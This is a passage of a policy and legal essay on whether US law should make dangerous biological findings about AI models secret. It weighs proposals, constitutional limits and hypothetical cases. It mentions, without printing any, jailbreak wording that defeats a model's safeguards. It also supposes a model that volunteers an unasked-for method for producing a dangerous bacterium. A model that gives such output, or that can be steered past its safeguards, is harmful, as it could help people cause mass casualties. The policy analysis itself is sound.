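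Mark and Scher's scheme would probably not cover a test result showing that an existing model helps with a pathogen, because such a result, unlike a better training method, can't help a rival build a more capable model. Congress would have to write a wider definition to cover it. That definition would raise most of the same constitutional problems, which Mark and Scher analyze in detail.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes matching secrecy to the level of danger. It breaks each dangerous capability into the steps that lead to it and sorts those steps into zones approaching a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. In biology, explaining a published laboratory protocol might belong in an early zone, and solving a production problem that has defeated experts might belong in a late one. A company would tell its government's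 AI safety institute about each step when tests first detected it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the capability approached the red line, if necessary by marking it as controlled or classifying it.

This recommendation concerns how the institute handles what it receives, so the company could still publish its own version. U.S. officials would also have to show that CAISI controlled the company's warning before they could classify it. But the zones are a useful idea for a statute, because a weak early sign of danger doesn't need the same protection as detailed help with a weapon.

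Other researchers want to control the data that developers use to train biological AI models. One framework sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would likely contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Tiered access could keep the most dangerous data from unvetted users while leaving most biological data open. But it would restrict training data, which is a different kind of information from a finding about a model's capabilities.

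Only one of these proposals relies on an existing born-secret category, and it concerns nuclear weapons. The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California, would have Energy Department laboratories test AI systems for nuclear risks before public release. It would apply to developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used a very large amount of computing power, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating Restricted Data and generating instructions or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon.

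Congress could copy the second of these for biology now, because it describes the dangerous output directly, but not the first, because there is no biological Restricted Data for a model to generate. This difference matters less if the aim is to make developers notice dangerous output and fix the model, since a law can define an incident without making the output secret.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy framework from November 2026, would have the government publish hazard levels for AI models. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and the safeguards that each requires, and would publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities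 and from the biosafety levels that set the precautions laboratories must take with a pathogen. Publishing the levels would let developers know the rules in advance, while the government could still keep its test questions secret.

Developers' own proposals also favor disclosure. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and release public reports on new models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of legislation that also includes independent tests and a power to block unsafe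 models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Neither proposal would restrict what people can say about the models.

### What a statute would have to settle

A narrow secrecy statute for biology might contain these provisions:

1. **Definition.** The law covers unpublished information that would substantially help someone make, enhance or spread a biological agent capable of mass casualties. This includes a method of getting such help from an AI model.
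2. **Decision.** Information becomes secret only when a senior official decides so in writing, after weighing the value of disclosure to medicine and defense, and notifies the people who hold it.
3. **Private findings.** The law applies whoever created the information and whoever paid for it.
4. **Release.** Secrecy ends after a year unless the official renews it, and ends sooner if the danger passes.
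5. **Penalties.** Only a person who has received notice and knowingly discloses the information commits a crime.
6. **Compensation.** The government pays for losses that the restriction causes.

The hardest part is defining what information to restrict. Congress could adapt the wording of the Atomic Energy Act and cover "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of biological weapons. The nuclear definition is tolerable partly because few people outside the industry handle plutonium, whereas hospitals handle dangerous bacteria every day. The biological definition would also cover a paper on how long anthrax spores survive in air, because it concerns the use of a weapon, even though the same findings are relevant to keeping post offices safe.

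A threshold for harm can still leave a definition of restricted information too broad. The threshold in Anthropic's draft, 50 deaths or serious injuries, is sensible for deciding when to block a model but would be a poor test for information. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill and putting 45 in the hospital. Any microbiology student learns how to grow salmonella. A definition that covered everything useful for an attack of that size would cover much of an undergraduate course, so the outline above requires both substantial help and mass casualties.

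Even those words leave much to judgment. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological capability will probably emerge along a spectrum rather than as a single clear line. A list of pathogens would be easier to apply but would miss surprises such as the mousepox result. Congress could combine the two approaches by listing the most dangerous agents and letting officials add specific findings about other agents.

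Several agencies could decide what to classify, and each has a drawback. HHS understands biology but also funds the research it would be judging. The defense agencies have experience with secrets but might restrict too much. CAISI understands the models but has no official with the authority to classify information. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) proposes an agency separate from any that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. The proposal covers oversight of biology in general, but its argument about conflicts of interest applies more strongly to classification, because outsiders cannot easily check a secret decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, a biosecurity bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would give the government a chance to clarify agencies' roles, and Congress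 could use it to address which agency should make classification decisions.

Because an official would have to decide to classify the information, it wouldn't be born secret, and a scientist could lawfully publish it before the notice arrived. Automatic secrecy would be worse for scientists, who would have to guess whether their results met a vague definition and could go to prison for guessing wrong. The Energy Department's rule on private nuclear information already requires a senior official's signature, so the outline follows the government's practice more closely than the text of the Atomic Energy Act.

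But officials cannot decide whether to classify a result they don't know about. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, they learn about inventions because inventors submit patent applications to the government. A biological statute would need a duty to report, perhaps limited to the largest developers and their evaluators. One possible template is Anthropic's draft, which would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. However, a company that expects a bad result to lead to a secrecy order might stop looking for bad results. Congress could reduce that temptation by requiring the tests, or by protecting companies from some lawsuits if they test early and fix what they find, as SecureBio recommends for other reasons.

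Nuclear law also offers a precedent for a restriction weaker than classification. The National Academies describe unclassified controlled nuclear information, which agencies can withhold from Freedom of Information Act requesters. A similar category for biology might let a company's engineers without security clearances read a finding and fix the model.

Besides raising a legal problem, penalties would be hard to enforce against people without security clearances. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because a trial can reveal more of them. Agencies punish the leaker administratively instead, which works for an employee who can lose a clearance. The government has nothing comparable to take away from a start-up or a university student, so it would have to choose between a public trial and doing nothing.

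### A vaccine study, a safety report and an unprompted answer

Suppose a company trying to improve a vaccine discovers that two small mutations let the virus escape the existing vaccine. Under a definition copied from the Atomic Energy Act, the result could become secret as soon as a scientist wrote it down. Colleagues without security clearances would have no right to read it, and the scientist might have to give up her own record of it.

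The narrow statute would work better, though still not well. It would let an official restrict the two mutations and leave the general warning public. But other vaccine makers need to know those mutations to design a replacement, and public health laboratories need them to recognize the strain if it appears naturally. The government could share the details with a list of approved scientists, though HHS found no workable way to do that during the H5N1 dispute. Since publishing the mutations might help an attacker but restricting them would certainly hurt defenders, the right decision in most such cases would be to publish.

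Suppose a developer writes a safety report with two parts. In the first, the developer states that its model has reached the "High" level for biological capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the next level, "Critical," as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. The second part is an appendix that identifies the production step the model helps with most once its safeguards are defeated, and gives the exact wording that defeats them.

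The narrow statute would handle this case well. The first part of the report would remain public because it is important to customers, researchers and legislators and of little use to an attacker. An official could restrict the appendix until the developer repaired the safeguard. Under the broad definition, the whole report would be data concerning biological weapons, and the company might have to withhold what a disclosure law required it to publish. Congress would need to specify which law prevailed.

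The broad definition would also affect evaluators who have never worked for the government on the models they evaluate. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that includes tests of chemical and biological risk (Gray Swan 2026). It pays for these evaluations itself and lets anyone reuse the results with attribution. A law that made those results secret would apply to every copy, including copies in countries where American law has little practical effect.

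In the third case, no human writes the information. A student asks a model for help with brewing yeast, and the model adds, unasked, a workable method for producing a dangerous bacterium. If biological information were born secret, sharing the answer would be illegal as soon as it appeared. Neither the student nor the company running the model would know this, and the only other copy might be on the company's servers among millions of ordinary conversations.

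Requiring notice protects the student, who commits no crime by showing the answer to a friend before anyone tells him it is secret. But notice does little to stop the model from giving the same answer to the next person who asks about yeast. The developer has to find the fault and block the output. For this, the ATOMIC Act's approach of treating the event as an incident and testing the model for it seems more useful than secrecy.

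The case also shows the risk of writing a law that covers dangerous information "in any form". Someone could argue that a model able to produce a secret method already contains it, so its weights are a secret document and nobody without a clearance may run the model. That would amount to a ban on the model, and if Congress wants a ban, it should impose one openly. A secrecy statute should exclude weights and leave them to laws on releasing or exporting models.

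### The case for a statute

The best reason to restrict biological information is that some mistakes may be irreversible. A company can fix a software flaw after someone publishes it, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. SecureBio describes biological risks as self-replicating and says they favor the attacker. Biological weapons also require less equipment than nuclear ones, because many tools for growing bacteria are in ordinary laboratories.

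Existing law leaves a gap. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to distribute information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, if the person intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or gives it to someone they know intends to use it that way. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. This law would not apply to a researcher who recklessly posts a recipe, or to a company that honestly misjudges what an attacker can do with its data.

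It is harder to show that the gap has caused much trouble. Responsible evaluators already withhold the most dangerous details, and SecureBio published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI supplied a corrected version. A statute would therefore matter most for careless or hostile publishers, but they are the least likely to report their findings or obey a notice.

Criminal penalties might still deter some of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that an international ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The estimate also concerns large projects that need investors, staff and many chips. One person can post a dangerous document in a few minutes, so the same deterrence may not apply.

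In handling Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. SecureBio warns that improvising like this would be far more dangerous in biology, where officials understand the risks less well. This is another persuasive argument for deciding in advance who acts and on what evidence. But SecureBio recommends access for independent evaluators, standard tests and checks on who can use advanced biological capabilities, and a secrecy law would provide none of these.

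### Objections and replies

Scientists would object that the law is too unclear to obey. Whether a result gives "substantial" help depends on the reader, since a method that is useless to a novice may save an expert a year. Requiring notice answers much of this objection, because no one would have to guess before an official decided. But a scientist choosing a research topic still can't know whether officials will restrict the result after three years of work, so she may choose a safer one.

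The most serious drawback is lost research. A National Academies committee concluded that restricting the flow of information in the life sciences was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and was likely to "weaken national and human security", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*. The committee reasoned that openness helps people protect themselves. This is convincing for vaccines and disease monitoring, where thousands of scientists contribute, but less convincing for a phrase that makes a particular model ignore its safeguards. Hospitals don't need that phrase, but the model's developer does, and developers of similar models may too.

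The committee's warning also predates current AI models. Openness was safer when a reader needed years of training to combine scattered papers into a working method. If a model can do some of that work, each published detail may help more people. This strengthens the argument for restricting information in general, though restricting any single finding becomes harder to justify because a capable model may be able to reconstruct it.

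Another objection is that an American law would not control foreign models or those that anyone can download. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, expects a major attack to involve either a downloadable model or a poorly protected commercial one. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers can put several layers of safeguards around a model they control, but downloadable models are hard to safeguard.

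The case for secrecy is stronger when a model can be downloaded, because the developer can't repair the copies and publicizing a weakness does less good. But anyone with the model can repeat the test. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide, which is too little for governments to detect reliably. Testing a finished model can take much less computing power. The government could reply that secrecy is still worthwhile if companies use a delay of a few months to improve the screening of DNA orders. That argument supports a short restriction much better than it supports the indefinite secrecy of the Atomic Energy Act.

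Secrecy can also hide risks from the people who bear them. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders already lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims. A secrecy law would give companies a respectable reason to refuse questions about bad results, and would give the same excuse to officials who had approved an unsafe model. A biological statute could copy the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but that ban is hard to enforce for the reasons given earlier.

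Congress could limit this problem by requiring a public summary of every restricted finding that names the model and states how serious the risk is but omits the method. It could also protect employees who report a restricted finding to Congress or a safety regulator. Neither provision would weaken security much. If officials could not describe a risk even in general terms without helping an attacker, they would have an unusually strong case for secrecy, and a judge could ask them in a closed hearing to prove that the description would help an attacker.

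On balance, the arguments for a short restriction on a few technical details are much stronger than those for a new category of Restricted Data. But the restriction would mostly require companies to do what responsible ones already do. Its value would depend on how often officials learned of a dangerous publication in time to stop it, and there is little evidence about that.

### Whether a statute would survive in court

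Congress would have to authorize a biological equivalent of Restricted Data. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, a principle called the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act could supply it, because that law exists to secure goods for national defense. By the same reasoning, HHS and the Commerce Department probably could not create a biological version of Restricted Data by regulation.

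Even with a statute, the agency would need time to write detailed rules. White House review can take up to 90 days before a proposed rule and another 90 before the final one, with public comment in between. Getting approval to send the same questions to ten or more companies can add more than 200 days. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from these steps. They are right that AI models change faster than regulations, but public comment may be the only chance for biologists to say that a definition is too broad, since they could not see the decisions made under it. A better approach would keep public comment for the definition and let officials decide quickly about individual findings.

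An order forbidding a company to publish its own finding would be a prior restraint. The government would probably have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. A statute would help the government, as it did in the *Progressive* case, but Congress cannot lower a constitutional standard by statute. The *Progressive* decision was also a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which is weak support for an entire system.

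In a case about a contagious agent, the government could show irreparable harm more easily than direct or immediate harm, because someone who reads a finding still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and spread the result, and may fail at any stage. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand hard evidence, and point out that the government could show what a nuclear bomb does, whereas no one has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Biology falls somewhere between the two. Everyone knows that an epidemic can kill millions, but the government would need evidence of how much closer one unpublished fact about one model brings an attack, and the usual written tests do not measure that.

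The government's chances would therefore depend on the finding. A judge might well stop a company from publishing a complete method for defeating a safeguard if a known terrorist group was trying to solve the production problem and the developer needed another week to repair the model. The government would have a much weaker case against the vaccine study, because publishing it would also save lives. An order against reporting a test score would almost certainly fail.

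A requirement that everyone submit biological papers for approval would face a separate set of rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide promptly, go to court and carry the burden of proof. Courts also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission for any reason they like. A biological statute could meet the procedural requirements by giving officials a few days to seek a judge's order and letting the author publish if officials missed the deadline. Clear standards would be harder to write because the subject is hard to define.

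Congress might try to avoid the rule against prior restraints by punishing people only after they publish. Such a law would still restrict speech because of its content, so the government would ordinarily have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish newspapers for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public importance unless it had a need of the highest order. Preventing a biological attack is surely such a need, so the dispute would be over whether punishing a particular publication was necessary to prevent one.

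Mark and Scher use *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to defend limits on releasing models, and suggest that AI-assisted biological weapons would be a close analogy. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid an American group from teaching peaceful methods of resolving conflict to designated foreign terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The case gives less support to a secrecy statute, because the law in *Holder* banned help given to particular organizations and left people free to speak independently about the same subjects. The decision supports a ban on sending a dangerous finding to a terrorist group more readily than a ban on publishing it.

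The statute would be easier to defend if it applied to models. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss but not a model's weights, which people cannot read and which work as instructions to a machine. If courts agreed, Congress could more easily restrict the release of a dangerous model than the release of a report about it. The source-code cases of the 1990s also support this view.

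Legal protection for the unprompted answer about bacteria is less certain. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with an AI model as the users' own speech. That argument is weak for this answer because the student did not ask for the method and had no message to convey. He could still claim a right to read it, since the Supreme Court has protected listeners as well as speakers. If he described the answer in a complaint about the model's safety, the complaint would plainly be his own speech, and punishing him for it would raise the same problems as punishing the company for its report.

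A criminal law must also give fair notice of what it forbids. This is another reason to require a written decision before anyone can commit the crime.

Compensation is a smaller problem, since a bad test result has no obvious market price. A company's claim for compensation would be stronger if secrecy kept it from selling a valuable product, such as a new vaccine, or if the government demanded the only copy of its data. The government might cite the Monsanto case to argue that a company that runs tests after the law passes has accepted its terms. But Monsanto got something in return for its data, and a developer testing its own model at its own expense may not. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it demanded, and refused to treat permission to sell the rest as a special benefit. Developers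 could use that reasoning if Congress made secrecy a condition of doing business. However, paying developers would not cure a First Amendment violation, because compensation is for property that the government was entitled to take.
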